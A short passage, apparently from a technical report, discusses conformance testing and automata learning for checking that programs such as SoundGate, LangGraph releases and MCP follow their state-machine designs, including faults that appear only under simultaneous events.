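A vendor with a verified design still has to check that the shipped program follows it. Khan's comparison of SoundGate with its model is a form of conformance testing that uses a written state machine instead of a learned one. If such a test fails, learning can help show what the program does instead, including any states missing from the design. Both methods need care with simultaneous events. When Khan planted five faults in SoundGate, tests that sent one operation at a time caught four. The fifth appeared only when a decision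 and a cancellation arrived together, and a separate concurrency test caught it.

Automata learning can also be used to compare releases, as it was for OpenSSL. Public bug reports describe two resume faults that entered LangGraph in its 1.1 releases and had disappeared by version 1.2.9. Comparing learned models might have caught them, but it would not have caught the fault where a changed answer is ignored, because every release Khan tested has it.

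Comparisons also depend on the events staying the same. MCP's July revision, for example, removed the handshake that any earlier model would start with. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.
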